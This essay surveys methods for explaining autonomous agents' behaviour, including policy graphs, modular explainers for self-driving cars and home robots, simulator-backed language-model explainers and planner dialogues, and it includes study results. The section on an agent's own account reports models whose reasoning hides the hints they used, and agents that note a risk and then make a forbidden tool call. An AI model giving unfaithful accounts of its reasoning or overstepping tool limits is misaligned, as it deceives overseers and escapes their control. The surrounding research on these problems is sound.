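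In *Taxi*, Dar (2026) measured how much such a graph can predict. Agents based on four language models reviewed 2,737 warnings from a tool that scans code for security flaws, and Dar sorted their steps into 29 kinds of behaviour. On runs held back for testing, knowing the current behaviour reduced the uncertainty about the next one from about 4.2 to 3.3 bits, roughly equivalent to narrowing 18 equally likely options to ten. Also knowing the previous behaviour reduced it by almost nothing more. The graph captures real regularities but leaves most of the uncertainty about the agent's next step.

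### The same behaviour for different reasons

Dar also found that agents which disagreed about a warning had usually investigated it in much the same way. In one case, two agents read the same three files in the same order and ran the same check, but one reported a vulnerability and the other dismissed the warning. Graphs of their steps would be identical up to the verdict and would not show why they disagreed.

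Lopez-Miguel and colleagues encountered a similar limit. In one task, once their agent had found everything it needed to finish, it finished immediately in only 30% of cases and took extra steps in the rest. The graph showed this habit, but the researchers say they do not know exactly why the agent had it.

An explainer that ascribes a reason to observed behaviour can get the reason wrong. One of the unsafe desires in the driving study is to ignore pedestrians, which covers driving towards them at medium or high speed without braking. The behaviour of the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe fits this description, but the car's software never recognised her as a pedestrian, so it makes little sense to say that the car intended to ignore one. The study's predicates come from the dataset's labels and map, so they describe what was on the road, which may differ from what a car's software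 detected.

This difficulty extends beyond policy graphs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that many different beliefs could lead to the same predictions about an agent, and that there may be no fact about which of them it has. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives mathematical limits on how well anyone can predict what an agent will do in new environments from behavioural data alone, even assuming that a model of the world guides its actions.

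Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that ascribing intentions to agents may not be strictly correct, but defend it as practical because people do it all the time. This defence is reasonable when the aim is to predict what an agent will do in familiar conditions. A pedestrian who sees a car slowing down can usually assume it intends to stop without knowing anything about its software. The defence is much weaker when someone needs to find a fault, because a car that failed to detect a pedestrian needs a different repair from one that detected her and drove on.

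One way to separate such cases is to compare an agent's behaviour with its internal representations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) judges behaviour against both the agent's internal beliefs and the true state of the world. But this requires access to the agent's internals, which the behavioural approach was meant to do without.

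## One interface with a separate explainer for each component

Investigators with access to a car's internals can check what each component passed to the next, but passengers and bereaved relatives don't know that the components exist. Winikoff therefore proposes that users put all their questions to one interface, as if the agent were a single thing. Behind the interface, each component has its own explainer, because a planner and an image classifier work differently and need different methods of explanation.

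Gilpin (2023) similarly argues in *Accountability Layers* that explaining one part is not enough when a machine with many parts fails. In Gilpin's scheme, each subsystem outputs reasons for its own behaviour in a shared symbolic language, and the user's explanation is a mostly causal chain of these reasons.

### The parts of the design

In Winikoff's design, the interface receives a question, passes it to one or more explainers and filters their answers using a model of the user, which includes details such as what that person already knows. Each component keeps its own decision log because different components need to record different things. For example, a component that applies rules has to record the facts it was treating as true when it selected a rule. Engineers who add a component to the agent also add an explainer and a log for it, without changing the rest of the design.

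The interface and the explainers also need a shared set of forms for questions and answers. The questions take the six forms on Winikoff's list, plus "why did you believe this?" Users might indicate what sort of answer they want, since a puzzled novice needs less detail than an expert trying to assign blame.

Each explainer builds its answers from factors that suit its component. The explainer for a BDI agent can cite beliefs, desires and valuings, while the explainer for an image classifier can highlight the part of the picture that mattered most. Any explainer, though, can join factors with words such as "and", so that the user can pick one factor and ask about it. It can also state how confident the component was, and include a reference, which marks a factor as coming from another component and shows where the interface should send a follow-up question.

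### How a question travels through the car

The car in Winikoff's hypothetical crash has three components. One handles sensing and continuous control. Another applies rules to common situations, such as changing lanes to avoid an obstacle. The third is a planner that handles unusual situations. It puts the safety of pedestrians first, then vehicles with people in them, then empty vehicles and property.

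In Winikoff's account of how such a decision might be made, the sensing component detects an obstacle but decides against stopping because another car is close behind. It calls the rules component, which decides against changing lane and calls the planner. The planner chooses to slow down and hit the obstacle as the least bad option. It gives pedestrians top priority, so it would probably have chosen differently if the sensing component had identified the obstacle as a person.

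The investigator has to work back along this chain. Winikoff gives the first question and answer and the fault the investigator eventually finds. The steps in between could go like this:

| Question | Explainer | Answer | Refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why didn't you stop? | Sensing and control | A car was close behind, and I could not perform another manoeuvre | Rules |
| Why couldn't you perform another manoeuvre? | Rules | There was a car beside me, and the planner found no better option | Planner |
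| Why was hitting the obstacle the best option? | Planner | The cars had people in them, and I believed the obstacle was not a person | Sensing and control |
| Why did you believe that? | Sensing and control | The packages hid the person's shape | None |

The last answer is the hardest to produce, because an image classifier doesn't record a reason for failing to recognise someone. Winikoff suggests that the explainer could run the classifier again on the image and on altered versions of it. If the classifier recognised a person once the packages were edited out, the packages would be the likely cause. This requires a working copy of the classifier as it was on the day of the crash. An explainer that uses only the log can stay separate from the agent, but the log may then have to store far more data.

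### Which explainer should answer

Winikoff's paper proposes a design but does not implement it, and it lists several unsolved problems. One is how the interface decides where to send a question. If each component has its own set of actions, the interface can look up the right component in a fixed index. Otherwise, the agent could tag each action with the component that chose it. The interface could also send every question to every explainer and let those that cannot help reply "don't ask me".

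Tags work less well when several components contribute to a decision. When Waymo's cars drove past school buses in the autumn of 2025, a tag would have pointed to the feature that clears the way for priority vehicles. That feature's explainer could have correctly reported that the car had calculated it was blocking the bus. But the investigator would have needed another reference, to the prediction software, to find the change that caused the problem.

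It is also unclear what the interface should do if it receives no useful answer, or several. *Explaining Multimodal Errors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Gilpin, Penubarthi and Kagal, 2021) deals with a related problem, in which the subsystems themselves reach conflicting decisions. Its program weighs the subsystems' outputs and the reasons for them according to a hierarchy of priorities. An interface could treat conflicting answers this way, although someone would have to set the priorities. Winikoff also raises the case where no single component is responsible, for example because several agents reached the outcome by following a protocol.

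"Why did you not do Y?" is harder to route because an action that never happened has no tag. Suppose the investigator asks why the car did not sound its horn. If a component considered the horn and rejected it, that component's log could contain the reason. Otherwise, the logs contain nothing about the horn, and the explainers would have to use their components to work out what could have led the car to sound it. "None of my components considered it" might be a correct and useful answer, but the interface could give it only if every explainer could confirm that its own component had not considered the horn.

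A complete log of everything the agent does could be enormous. Some debugging tools can rewind a program to any earlier point while storing only key information, and the same approach would help here. The logs also have to record which component supplied each piece of information, or the explainers cannot include references. Since the logs may become evidence, nobody should be able to alter them. Winikoff mentions encryption and separate hardware as possible safeguards.

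### A home robot with five explainers

Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) built and tested *HEXAR*, a system of this kind, on TIAGo, a wheeled robot that fetches objects and delivers messages in a home. They point out that people ask why the robot did not go to the kitchen rather than why its pose estimation failed. HEXAR is an add-on that reads the messages and logs the robot already produces, so engineers do not have to rebuild the robot. If the logs lack detail, its explanations will also lack detail.

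The robot had five modules, and the researchers deliberately gave each a different kind of explainer.

| Module | What it does | How its explainer works |
|---|---|---|
| Task planner | Turns a request into a sequence of skills | A language model reads the request, the plan, any errors and the status of each skill |
| Navigation | Drives the robot between rooms | A language model reads filtered navigation logs, guided by examples of what can go wrong |
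| Ask human for help | Finds a person, approaches, asks for help and confirms that the person has helped | A causal model identifies what would have led to a different outcome |
| Text to speech | Speaks to people | A template reports that a sentence was too long for the time limit |
| Pizza recommender | Suggests a pizza based on the available ingredients | LIME, a method that ranks inputs by their influence on a decision, picks out the most relevant ingredient |

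A selector chooses one explainer for each question. It first checks the robot's most recent plan. If the plan was invalid, it chooses the planner's explainer, and if a skill failed, it chooses the explainer for that skill. If it finds neither problem, a language model reads the question and picks the best-matching explainer. The selector also gives the chosen explainer a record of what the task was, when it took place and how each skill ended.

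The researchers compared HEXAR with two alternatives. In the first, a single language model received all the logs and other information HEXAR used and answered the question directly. In the second, all five explainers answered every question, and a language model, told only to select the relevant information, merged their answers.

The test used 20 situations, such as an obstacle blocking the robot's path, a person refusing to help or a plan that did not do what the user had asked. The researchers caused most of the problems by changing settings, placing obstacles or inserting faulty plans. They ran each situation with three tasks in a studio apartment and recorded the 60 runs. They asked three questions about each run, ranging from "What happened?" to more specific ones such as "Why did it take you so long?" Each of the three systems answered every question, giving 180 answers per system.

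Three of the paper's co-authors judged the 540 answers independently. They saw the true cause of each problem but not which system had written the answer. They marked whether each answer contained the root cause and whether it included anything false, and the final score was the majority verdict. An answer counted as accurate only if it contained the root cause and nothing false. The judges disagreed on about 1% of the answers for each mark.

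| System | Root cause present | False information present | Accurate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.73 s |
| All five explainers, merged | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.05 s |
| Single language model | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.86 s |

The merged system usually found the root cause but often added something untrue. In one case, the robot could not move because it was plugged into its charger. HEXAR gave only this reason, while the merged system gave it and wrongly added that the plan had left out going to the kitchen to collect the coffee. Love and colleagues trace most of these errors to the planner's explainer, which tended to report faults in plans that had none. Winikoff's idea of sending every question to every explainer depends on each explainer detecting when a question is outside its scope, but one based on a language model may give a plausible answer instead.

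HEXAR chose the right explainer in 179 of the 180 cases. The one mistake came when the planner left out a trip to the living room to deliver a book. For the question "Why didn't you go to the living room?", the selector chose the navigation explainer, which answered that it did not have enough information. The robot never tried to go there, so the navigation logs contained nothing about the trip. Winikoff warned about this kind of "why not Y?" question. HEXAR gave about a dozen inaccurate answers in total, so nearly all of them came from correctly chosen explainers.

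The selector's task was fairly easy, though. Each situation had one main cause, which the researchers had assigned to one module, and the selector could often identify that module from a failed skill without interpreting the question. The rule could also go wrong in ordinary use. If the robot recommended a pizza and then got stuck on its way to the kitchen, a user who asked "why that pizza?" would get an explanation of the navigation failure. Questions about yesterday's task would also cause problems, because the selector looks only at the latest plan.

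The test also included little of the interaction between components that matters in the crash Winikoff discusses. HEXAR allows one explainer to call on another, but Love and colleagues say their explainers depended on each other only to a limited extent. In the Tempe crash, the software that misclassified the pedestrian did not report a failure, so a selector that looks for failed modules would have found none.

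HEXAR's advantage over the single language model also varied by module. The single model was competitive on planning, navigation, speech and pizza, but did much worse on asking people for help, where HEXAR used a causal model. Eight of the 20 situations involved asking for help, so a test with fewer of them would probably have shown a smaller gap. Every language model in the test was a copy of phi4, a 14-billion-parameter model that runs on a home computer's graphics card. A more capable model might produce better explanations from the same logs.

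The 180 cases are also less informative than 180 independent cases would be, because they cover only 20 situations and an explainer that fails on one version of a situation will probably fail on the others. Since the judges checked answers against known causes, the results are good evidence of accuracy in these situations. But no users took part, so the test does not show whether people would understand the answers or find them useful.

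### Recording decisions in a standard form

HEXAR used whatever the robot already logged. Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Davey (2024), in *Design Patterns for Explainable Agents (XAg)*, instead have developers build every decision in a form that is easy to explain later. Their design pattern, TriQPAN, is named after its five steps:

1. **Trigger:** an event starts the decision, such as a low battery reading.
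2. **Query:** the agent looks up the information it needs.
3. **Process:** it uses this information to choose what to do.
4. **Action:** it carries out the choice.
5. **Notify:** it announces what has changed and records the whole decision, including the criteria it used.

The notification from one decision can trigger the next, so the records form a chain that an explainer can follow. Each decision is allowed to depend only on its trigger and the information the agent looked up. Engineers can therefore test whether a record is faithful by rerunning the decision with the same inputs and checking that the agent chooses the same action.

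In their version of the coffee example, the agent rates each plan with a formula:

rating = score for quality × score for cost × availability

Kitchen coffee scores 0.3 for quality because it is bad, 1 for cost because it is free, and 1 on the last factor because a staff card is available, so its rating is 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3. Office coffee is better, at 0.5, and also free, but it scores 0 on the last factor because Ann is out, so its rating is 0.5 × 1 × 0 = 0. If Ann had been in, office coffee would have won by 0.5 to 0.3. The record contains this comparison, so an explainer does not have to infer the preference.

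The records can also be used to answer questions about patterns over time, such as whether the agent always gets coffee within ten minutes of starting work. The second test was a search-and-rescue drone that follows simple reactive rules. It explained, for example, that it was returning to base because its battery was low. Rodriguez and colleagues say that TriQPAN works with any architecture, but they tried it only on these two examples and did not test it with users. For a trained policy, the recorded criterion might be only "the network gave this action the highest score".

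A follow-up paper, *Requirements-based Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems* (Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Winikoff, 2025), linked each recorded decision to the written requirement behind it. An explainer can then identify the requirement the agent was supposed to meet, and a monitor can check whether it did. The system detected a range of errors that the researchers had planted in the coffee agent. It collects its records with OpenTelemetry, a widely used tool for monitoring ordinary software, and sends them to a separate store that the explainer can search.

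These records use the programmer's terms, which may not match the user's question. Mauri and Minor's *Towards Explainable BDI Agents for End-users* addresses this problem for a simulated fleet of self-driving electric tricycles. A customer who asks "Why is my trike late?" is not asking about any one decision, so the program starts from a list of possible answers, such as that the trike had to serve another customer first, and tests each against the log. To test that answer, it checks whether the previous customer's trip was due to end after the new trip was supposed to start. A language model then puts the confirmed answer into everyday words.

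This keeps the language model from choosing the cause, but the explainer can only find causes that someone has thought of. The simulation does not include traffic jams, for example, so the list would need another answer to cover a real trike stuck in traffic. Mauri and Minor have worked through the example in pseudocode. They plan to build the full system and study which questions people would ask.

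### Sending everything through one component

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, first published at a workshop in 2022, avoids much of the routing problem by sending all of the robot's information to a "Central Executive", which consists of the robot's BDI agent and a single explainer. Other components may communicate directly to avoid bottlenecks, as long as the Central Executive receives the same information at the same time. Winikoff prefers a separate log for each component because the components' needs differ, but a central store makes it less likely that an explainer will lack information another component had.

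The paper's example is a wheeled rover that measures radiation in a nuclear waste store. When an operator asks why it went to waypoint C instead of B, the rover answers that its sensors detected an obstacle on the way to B. It could show a picture for the operator to check. A safety inspector might ask, "why can't you go to Waypoint X?" The explainer then starts a dry run of the instruction to go there and reports that the waypoint is too close to a storage drum.

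This is one way to answer "why not Y?" when the agent never considered Y. It works because the agent's written plans include conditions that the explainer can check, but it may require changes to the agent's reasoning cycle. The rover is only a worked example, and the researchers left building and testing the architecture to future work.

### Agents without separate components

All these designs assume that an agent has separate components to explain. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are moving to "end-to-end" neural networks, which take in raw sensor data and directly output steering commands. In such a car, the investigator's question about the pedestrian could not be passed from a planner to an image classifier, because the two would not be separate. The user would still have one interface, but a single explainer behind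 it would have to explain the whole network.

Companies may accept this drawback. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that the company used a modular approach because it was "so much easier to debug". Tesla abandoned that approach after finding that human values were very hard to write into code.

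Love and colleagues reply that modular robots remain essential. They cite a 2023 study in which end-to-end systems did well at finding objects in simulation, but modular ones did better in the real world. Modular robots also produce intermediate information that people can understand, such as a planned path. Waymo has tried end-to-end tools but decided for safety reasons not to rely on them alone, according to Axios. These are reasons to build modular agents, but they do not help someone who needs an explanation from a car already on the road that runs on a single network.

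A more promising reply is that engineers can train a system end to end and still keep some of its internal information readable. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose components pass learned numerical representations to one another, and that also produces structured descriptions of objects and the road. An explainer could use these descriptions to check whether the car had detected a pedestrian. But the reason for an action may lie in numerical information that the descriptions leave out, so an explainer that cites only the descriptions could give a plausible but unfaithful answer.

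## A language model that answers for any agent

A self-driving car that runs on a single neural network has no separate modules to inspect, but it still records what its sensors detected and what it did. A large language model can read these records and answer questions about them in ordinary language. It doesn't need a goal-plan tree or a hand-written list of desires, and it can handle questions in almost any wording. In principle, the same model could answer questions about a BDI agent, a planner, a trained policy or another language model.

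In an early attempt, *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) learned a compact description of an agent from only its observed states and actions, then gave the description to a language model. Users could ask follow-up and counterfactual questions, and they found the explanations as helpful as a human expert's. But a helpful explanation may not be faithful, and, as with policy graphs, behaviour alone doesn't show why the agent acted.

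Later systems differ mainly in where the language model gets its information. It may read the agent's logs, run a simulator or planner to find out what would have happened, or rely on the agent's own account of its reasoning.

### Reading the logs

Sobrín-Hidalgo, González-Santamarta and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Autonomy*, explained a robot's actions with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers questions using text that a program looks up. The robot's log entries go into a database, each with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program converts the user's question into numbers in the same way and gives the language model the entries that match most closely. The researchers tried this on a navigation task from a robotics competition and asked technical users to rate the results.

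Closeness in meaning is only a rough guide to whether a log entry is relevant to a question. Someone who asks a robot why their tea is late may need the entry about a blocked corridor, which mentions neither tea nor lateness. *Neurosymbolic Explanation Selection in Robotics* (2026), a follow-up to the household question study by Wachowiak and colleagues, instead links each log to a step in the robot's plan and has a language model pick the relevant steps. On 180 questions about six plans, this method scored 0.91, where 1 means selecting all the relevant steps and no others. Matching by numbers scored 0.62, and matching by keywords and grammar scored 0.02. In a preliminary study, 30 users tended to prefer the language model's combined explanations to raw logs.

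A robot that works for months also collects more than it can store or search quickly. In *Learning to Forget*, Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues (2026) gave the humanoid robot ARMAR-7 a memory that summarises events in layers and deletes details that seem irrelevant. This made the memory 45% smaller, but in a first round of questions the versions that forgot did roughly half as well as one that kept everything. Users could then tell the robot what it should have remembered, and its accuracy on a second round of similar questions was 70% higher. Most remaining errors occurred because the language model failed to find a fact still in the memory.

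Learning from feedback works for questions that keep coming up, such as where the keys are. It is less suited to accident investigations, because the investigator may need a detail that nobody has asked about before. The live robot took 47 seconds on average to add new events to its memory, and once took over seven minutes, so its answer to "why did you just do that?" might leave out the event in question.

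### When the log lacks the fact

A language model writes text that is likely given what it has read. If a log shows only that a robot went to the kitchen and came back without a cup, "all the cups were dirty" is a likely explanation whether or not it is true. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that without the relevant logs, a model's answers may follow common patterns of language unrelated to what the robot did.

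Retrieval can hide the gap, because a search for the closest entries returns something even when no entry contains the answer. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) tested this with general-knowledge questions after removing the passages that supported the answers. A system that could search by meaning declined to answer 76.7% of the time and gave a wrong, unsupported answer 12.8%. A system whose language model searched for explicit combinations of words declined 82.8% of the time and gave such answers 8.3%. The researchers attribute the difference to repeated searches with no results, which they consider a clearer sign that the evidence is missing.

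An agent should often decline a user's question or ask for more detail. For *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed 50 people videos of indoor spaces and collected 500 questions for a robot. Of these, 32.4% were too vague or asked for something the robot could not have known. The researchers then wrote 1,636 questions that a robot should decline to answer. People declined 91% of them, while the best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined 43%.

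That model did well when the video lacked the information, declining 86% of questions such as who had put a vase on the table. It declined only 40% of questions with a false assumption, such as what a non-existent teddy bear was made of. When a question could refer to several objects, such as "the white cabinet" in a room with more than one, it declined just 4%. Newer models may do better, but questions about a robot's logs can have the same problems. If someone asks "Why did you throw away my letter?" and the robot didn't throw one away, the explainer should correct the assumption instead of supplying a reason.

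A model that reads all of the logs can still answer incorrectly even when they contain the answer. This happened in about a third of cases when Love and colleagues gave a single model all of their robot's logs.

### Questioning a simulator

Logs record only what happened, so they can't show what the agent would have done in other circumstances. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, a system that lets a language model test such circumstances in a simulator of the agent and its surroundings.

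The idea comes from a theory of how people choose which causes to mention. When a drunk driver hits a tree, people tend to mention the drinking and not the tree, because in similar situations crashes are linked much more consistently to drinking than to that tree. AXIS looks for causes of this kind by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the agent still does what the user asked about.

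In one example, a user asks why vehicle 0 moved into the left lane. AXIS converts the record of the scene into text, including positions, speeds and named manoeuvres such as "change lane left". The language model receives this text with the question and chooses a query for the simulator. A query can look up what a vehicle was doing at a given time, make a vehicle do something else, remove a vehicle or add one.

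| Query | Result | The model's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| What was vehicle 2 doing? | It was giving way | It did not affect the decision |
| What was vehicle 1 doing? | It was changing lane to the right | It was merging into vehicle 0's lane |
| What if vehicle 0 had stayed in its lane? | Both vehicles continued in the same lane | Staying would have been less safe and less efficient |
| What if vehicle 1 had not been there? | Vehicle 0 stayed in its lane | The lane change was a response to vehicle 1 |

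After each query, the simulator returns what the vehicles did and scores vehicle 0 on measures such as avoiding collisions. The language model writes a provisional explanation and chooses the next query. It stops after ten rounds, or earlier if it judges it has enough information, and then combines everything into a final answer. In this example, the answer is that vehicle 0 changed lanes because vehicle 1 had blocked its path and was slowing it down.

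### How AXIS did in the driving tests

The researchers tested AXIS on ten traffic scenarios with up to five vehicles each. Five involved normal driving, two included a vehicle that behaved irrationally, and three included a vehicle hidden from view. They used five language models and asked up to three questions about each scenario. For comparison, each model also answered from the initial record alone, without the simulator.

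Another language model, Claude 3.5, rated the answers in place of human raters. It scored each explanation's correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing it with an expert's. It also used the explanation to predict the vehicle's goal and next action. Without an explanation, it predicted 56% of goals and 53% of actions correctly. Each cell in the table gives the result without the simulator first, then the result with AXIS.

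| Language model | Correctness (1 to 5) | Goals predicted | Next actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

The correctness scores rose for all five models, but the comparison gave AXIS an advantage. AXIS produced an explanation in each round, and the researchers reported the one that Claude scored highest for correctness and user preference combined, while the models without the simulator had only one attempt. A working explainer couldn't choose its best round this way because it would have no expert's answer to help it. The percentages also appear to come from only about 22 questions per model, so GPT-4.1's gain in predicting goals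 amounts to about three more correct predictions.

The explanations give better evidence that the simulator helps. Without it, GPT-4.1's explanation for the lane change was that vehicle 1 had moved ahead, "creating space". In fact, vehicle 1 had cut in front and was about to slow down. With AXIS, all five models produced explanations with the right cause, and Gyevnár and colleagues report correct explanations for all the normal driving scenarios.

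AXIS did worse when other vehicles behaved irrationally or were hidden. The language models seemed to treat every driver as following the rules, and they never queried the simulator about a driver who broke them. They also tended to miss the role of hidden vehicles, even though their instructions included a note that there might be some. Even when the simulator returns a correct result for every query, the real cause can go undiscovered if the language model never queries the simulator about it.

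The simulator also has to behave like the real agent. In an earlier version of the paper, Gyevnár and colleagues (2025) require only that the simulator can override an agent's actions and continue from there, which most multi-agent training environments allow. But to simulate a commercial car, an outsider would need the company's software or a good imitation of it.

The four queries also do not cover every kind of cause. They change which vehicles are present and how those vehicles behave, but not how a car's software interprets the scene. For example, they cannot show how the Uber car in Tempe would have behaved if it had classified the woman as a pedestrian from the start. That would require a new query that changes the classification, connected to a simulator that includes the perception software.

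### Questioning a planner

When the agent is a planner, the explainer can calculate the answer from the planning problem. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, use a language model only to translate. The model turns the user's question into a formal one, a separate program works out the answer, and the model puts the result into words.

The explainer deals with goals that can't all be met. A conflict is a set of goals that are impossible together but become possible if the user drops any one of them. A correction is a set of goals whose removal makes the rest possible, with nothing removed unnecessarily. Suppose a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but cooking and the match are both in the evening. Cooking and the match form a conflict, and either one alone is a correction. If the current plan includes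 the match and the parent asks, "How can I find time to cook dinner?", the explainer finds that the match must be dropped.

The researchers tested this with 131 people, who had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon. There were 19 goals, each worth points, and 224 conflicts among them. One group of 65 chose from a fixed set of questions and received answers built from templates. The other 66 could type any question or click on one that the language model suggested.

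| Measure | Templates | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average best score (maximum 27) | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Participants who reached the maximum | 9 of 65 | 10 of 66 |
| Average number of questions asked | 22.8 | 11.4 |
| Average number of queries to the explanation program | 22.8 | 41.7 |

The two groups scored almost the same, and the difference was not statistically significant. People with the language model asked half as many questions as the template group but obtained more information, because one question such as "Can I add any other goals?" set off a separate query for each goal. They also rated the explanations as significantly more helpful for improving their plans and making the task easier. In the language model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), but there was no such link in the template group. The conversations may have helped,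 or the more motivated participants may have both asked more and planned better.

About 62% of the questions in the language-model group were suggestions that people had clicked on, so the freedom to ask anything mattered less than one might expect. Users in a pilot study had often struggled to think of questions. The researchers had also switched off the feature that lets users add their own goals, so that everyone would have the same task.

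The language model correctly translated 91 of the 100 questions checked. Most of the errors were unnecessary requests for clarification or attempts to answer without consulting the program. The researchers did not check whether the final answers matched the program's results. This gap is important because the language model selects and summarises those results, so it could leave out the conflict that matters even when the program's calculation is correct.

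### An agent's own account

If the agent is a language model, users can read the reasoning in its transcript or ask it why it did something. When asked, the model writes a new answer based largely on the transcript, much as a model would when explaining another agent's log. If the agent in the aquarium example never wrote down that it was assuming the children lived in the state, it might later justify the assumption with a sensible reason that had played no part in its choice.

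The reasoning that a model writes before it acts could be better evidence, but it often leaves things out. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues on models that used hints to reach their answers. The models' written reasoning mentioned the hint in fewer than 20% of cases.

Recent experiments with agents give more mixed results. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), agents had to move files, some of which were locked. The researchers paired records that differed only in whether a file was locked, then swapped the reasoning the model had written for each. When the file was locked but the reasoning came from the unlocked version, one model moved it anyway in 43 of 114 pairs and another in 41 of 104. In another test, where the lock changed during the task, swapping the records but keeping the same reasoning made a difference in at most two pairs. The written reasoning therefore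 influenced what these agents did. But both models were small, and the result doesn't show that the reasoning mentioned everything that affected their actions.

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) examined where agents' actions stop following from their reasoning. The agents played poker in a simulator that had a reference action for every decision. They nearly always carried out the decision they had stated, with mismatches in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. Their decisions followed less reliably from their reasoning, since an agent might state a rule and then misapply it. When Haiku did this, it erred towards caution 99.5% of the time. In such cases, an explainer that quoted Haiku's stated rule would give the user a reason that did not lead to the decision and omit the model's tendency to play safe.

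Wang's study also shows that a test of faithfulness can easily mislead. When a program worked out the agents' decisions from free text, the mismatch between decision and action appeared to be 22–26%. Most of that mismatch disappeared once the agents marked their decisions with an explicit tag.

Other work finds more serious gaps. *Mind the GAP* looks for agents that mention a risk in their reasoning and then make the forbidden tool call. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that an agent's plans and its reasons for using a tool may be justifications that did not determine the outcome, and that the agent may store them in its memory. A later explanation could then cite them as fact.

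### A common interface with unequal evidence

Language models have largely solved the interface problem. In the planning study, even a small model from 2025 could match most questions to the right formal query, and the same way of asking would work for a BDI agent or a driverless car. The questions a model can answer truthfully still depend on what the architecture allows the agent to record.

A language model can fill a gap in its evidence with something plausible, and its answers are equally fluent whether they come from a log, a simulation or a guess. Supporters of this approach could reply that every explainer depends on its evidence. Winikoff's procedure for BDI agents, for example, also goes wrong if the log is incomplete. But a template with a missing entry usually fails in a way that the user can see.

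Builders can reduce this risk by having a separate program determine the answer, as in the planning study. That program handled only six types of question, all about which goals a plan could meet, and people also ask household robots many things that no planner could answer. For those questions, the interface could show the log entry or simulator run behind each answer, and reply that it has no record when there is none. If a user asked about the school bus in Austin, it could show the car's query to the remote worker and the reply "No". It might have only the camera images and the steering command to explain why a single neural network steered left.

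## Shared requirements instead of a shared mechanism

Some researchers conclude that no single method will answer everyone's questions about every agent. They propose shared requirements instead, which would specify which questions an agent must be able to answer, for whom and from what records. Builders could then choose their own methods.

*Attention to Context Is What xAI Needs* (Patel, 2026) gives some evidence that people need more than one method of explanation. Patel interviewed 26 people, including pedestrians, drivers, legal experts, first responders and AI developers, about crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot switched itself off shortly before the car hit a stationary emergency vehicle. Some asked why Autopilot had switched off less than a second before impact instead of braking. One asked whether the car had detected the flashing lights and, if so, why it hadn't stopped, given that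 other Teslas had swerved to avoid people. Most also wanted to know how the system was designed and trained.

Patel then looked for existing methods that might answer these questions. A heat map could show which part of an image most influenced the car's classification, but not why the car failed to distinguish a fire engine parked at an angle from ordinary traffic. Patel concluded that even one person asking about one kind of crash would need several methods. Patel did this only on paper and assumed that the car's components were neural networks, so the exercise doesn't show that the chosen methods would work on a Tesla.

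### Which methods can answer which questions

A single method would leave out many of the questions that Wachowiak and colleagues collected for household robots. The table compares four approaches: Winikoff's goal-plan procedure, policy graphs, separate explainers behind one interface, and a language model that reads the robot's logs.

Nobody has tested all four methods on these questions, so the entries are interpretations of the published methods, not experimental results. "Yes" means the method could answer a typical question in the category if it had the right data. "Partly" means it could answer only some of the questions or give only part of an answer. "No" means it has no procedure for answering them.

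| Category (share) | Goal-plan procedure | Policy graph | Separate explainers | Language model with logs | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution details (21.4%) | No | No | Partly | Yes | Actions, objects, amounts and settings |
| Abilities (12.6%) | No | No | Partly | Yes | A list of skills and their limits |
| Assessment of itself or the task (10.7%) | No | No | Partly | Partly | Results of checks and a standard for success |
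| Why (9.8%) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Goals, beliefs, preferences and rejected options |
| State of the environment (8.1%) | No | No | Partly | Partly | Sensor readings, sometimes new ones |
| Time (6.5%) | No | No | Partly | Yes | Start and end times |
| How did you know (6.4%) | No | No | Yes | Partly | The source of each belief |
| Mental state (6.2%) | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Beliefs and goals |
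| Potential issues (6.1%) | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Past failures or a simulator |
| How did you decide (5.4%) | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | The criteria and the options compared |
| Future actions (4.3%) | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | The current plan and outstanding jobs |
| Technical details (2.7%) | No | No | Partly | Yes | The manual, settings and battery level |

A method limited to why-questions covers 9.8% of the dataset. The goal-plan procedure would cover less than that, because 26 of the 190 why-questions are about failures, such as "Why did you bump into the bed?", and bumping into a bed is not a step in any plan. The procedure could also help with "how did you decide" questions, since it reports the conditions and preferences behind each choice, but total coverage would still be 15.2% at most. A BDI robot's log might well contain the time it finished cleaning,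 but the procedure has no step for reporting it.

Policy graphs could contribute to five categories, which make up 31.8% of the questions, but would not fully cover any of the five. The graphs describe what an agent usually does, while people often ask about one particular run.

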